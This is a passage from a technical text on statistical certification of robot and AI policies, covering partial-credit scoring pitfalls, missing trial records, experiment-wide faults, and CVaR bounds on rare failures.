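Partial-credit scores make comparisons faster, but they can favor the wrong policy. In Badithela and colleagues' experiments, a robot scored 0.5 for grasping an object, 0.75 for carrying it to the right place without releasing it properly, and 1 for finishing the task. Under this scoring, a policy that always carries the object to the right place but never releases it has a mean score of 0.75, while one that finishes the task 70% of the time and otherwise never grasps the object has a mean of 0.70.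 A certificate that requires a mean score of at least 0.72 would therefore accept the policy that never finishes the task.

If the engineer cares about the success rate, she can derive a lower bound on it from the mean score. An incomplete trial scores at most 0.75, so a policy with success rate s has a mean score of at most s + 0.75(1 − s). A lower bound L on the mean score therefore implies a success rate of at least 4L − 3, which is 60% when L is 0.9. She could instead test the success rate directly and give that test its own share of α.

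A score from a learned model adds another source of error. In section 9, a neural network scored the harmfulness of a language model's responses, and the certificate covered only those scores. SureSim's correction could help, because the statistical method behind it was originally designed to combine many machine predictions with a few human labels. Experts would score a random sample of the responses, and the average difference between their scores and the network's would be used to correct the network's scores for the rest. The result would still depend on how well the experts define harm.

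Snyder and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Developers who need a significant result may choose tasks and scoring rules that make it easier to get one.

### Missing trials

A crash can destroy the record of the trial in which it happened, so the remaining records can make the policy look safer than it is. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the engineer can count every missing return as 0. This cannot raise the mean, so a valid lower bound for the completed data is also valid for μ.

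Counting missing returns as 0 lowers the mean by an amount that does not shrink with more data. Suppose a policy has a mean return of 0.84 and the recording system loses 5% of trials at random. The mean then drops to 0.798, so the engineer can never reliably certify a threshold of 0.8, even with a million trials. Without further assumptions she cannot do better, because the same records could come from a policy whose missing returns were all 0.

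*Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger assumption that all returns, including the missing ones, follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is known and a fixed share of records is missing for reasons related to the returns, the width of the narrowest valid interval shrinks like 1/√(log n), where n is the number of trials. Going from a thousand trials to a million then makes the interval only about 29% narrower, instead of the usual 97%. If neither the standard deviation nor the shares of random and non-random losses are known, the interval stops shrinking. This happens even if every loss was random, because the data cannot rule out that some losses were related to the returns.

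Preventing the loss of trial results therefore helps more than running extra trials. An engineer can create a record of each trial before it begins and add the result afterwards, which at least shows how many results are missing.

### A fault in the whole experiment

A single fault can also corrupt every trial at once. For example, an error in the scoring program might mark all trials as successes. Suppose that such a fault has probability at most η, and that the engineer's test certifies an unsafe policy with probability at most β when there is no fault. The total probability of certifying an unsafe policy can then be as high as

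η + (1 − η)β.

To keep this at or below α, she must run the test at β = (α − η)/(1 − η). With α = 0.05 and η = 0.02, certifying a success rate of 95% takes 68 trials without a failure, instead of the 59 needed when η = 0. With η = 0.049 it takes 134. She can claim 99.9% confidence only if the chance of a fault is below 0.1%, however many trials she runs.

Han, Cheng and Jing (2026), in *Honest confidence sets under experiment-level failure*, study the case where η equals α. They prove that, for the mean of normally distributed data, any valid interval computed from the data alone can be as wide as the whole permitted range, whatever the sample size. If the interval could miss the true mean when no fault occurs, a fault might produce exactly the data that make it miss, and the total error would then exceed α. The same argument rules out certifying a policy from pass/fail trials.

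Han and colleagues show that a random number generated independently of the experiment removes the deadlock. In the pass/fail case with η = α = 0.05, the engineer could refuse the policy at random 16% of the time and otherwise apply a test with β = 0.01. The total error is then 0.84 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or 5%. Few engineers would want to reject a good policy at random, though.

A second experiment with separate equipment and scoring software is more attractive. If faults in the two experiments are independent, each with probability at most 5%, and the engineer certifies only when both experiments pass, 34 trials without a failure in each (68 in total) are enough to establish a success rate of 95%. No number of trials in a single experiment would be enough. A second experiment would not help if it shared a scoring error with the first.

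### Good averages and rare disasters

A valid certificate for the mean can still allow occasional disasters. Two policies can both have a mean score of 0.84 when one scores 0.84 in every trial and the other crashes in 2% of trials, scoring 0, and scores 0.857 in the rest.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes the two policies. At level q, CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction q of trials. For q = 5%, it is 0.84 for the steady policy and 0.51 for the one that crashes.

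Anderson's band also gives a lower bound on CVaR, because it limits the whole distribution. Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller developed bounds of this kind in 2019, in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*. The worst distribution in the band moves a share ε of the probability to 0, which takes up part of the worst share q. The remaining q − ε consists of the lowest observed returns, so the bound is

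(1/q) × (the total contribution of the lowest q − ε of the sample).

Here each of the n returns contributes its value divided by n. At q = 1 this is Anderson's bound for the mean. If ε is at least q, the bound is 0. At α = 0.05 the band needs 600 trials to give any information about the worst 5% of returns, and about 15,000 for the worst 1%. With the 50 trials of the ice-pouring test, it would give no information about the worst 17%.

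A bound on a mean can do better if the engineer chooses a cutoff c before testing. Let the shortfall of a return be the amount by which it falls below c, or 0 if it does not. Even if all the shortfall occurs in the worst share q of trials, its average there is the overall average divided by q. Therefore

CVaR ≥ c − (mean shortfall)/q.

The engineer can put Gaffke's upper bound on the mean shortfall into this formula. Bounding the tail needs more data because the formula divides by q, which at q = 5% multiplies any error in the mean shortfall by twenty.

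The table gives 95% lower bounds for samples made by repeating the example sample. The worst 5% of these returns are all 0.62.

| Trials | Mean, Gaffke | Worst 5%, equal-width band | Worst 5%, shortfall below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The shortfall method works well here because 0.6 happens to lie just below the lowest return. A cutoff of 0.9 would give a negative bound on the same data. The band needs no cutoff and covers every level q at once, so the engineer can decide after the test how much of the tail to examine.
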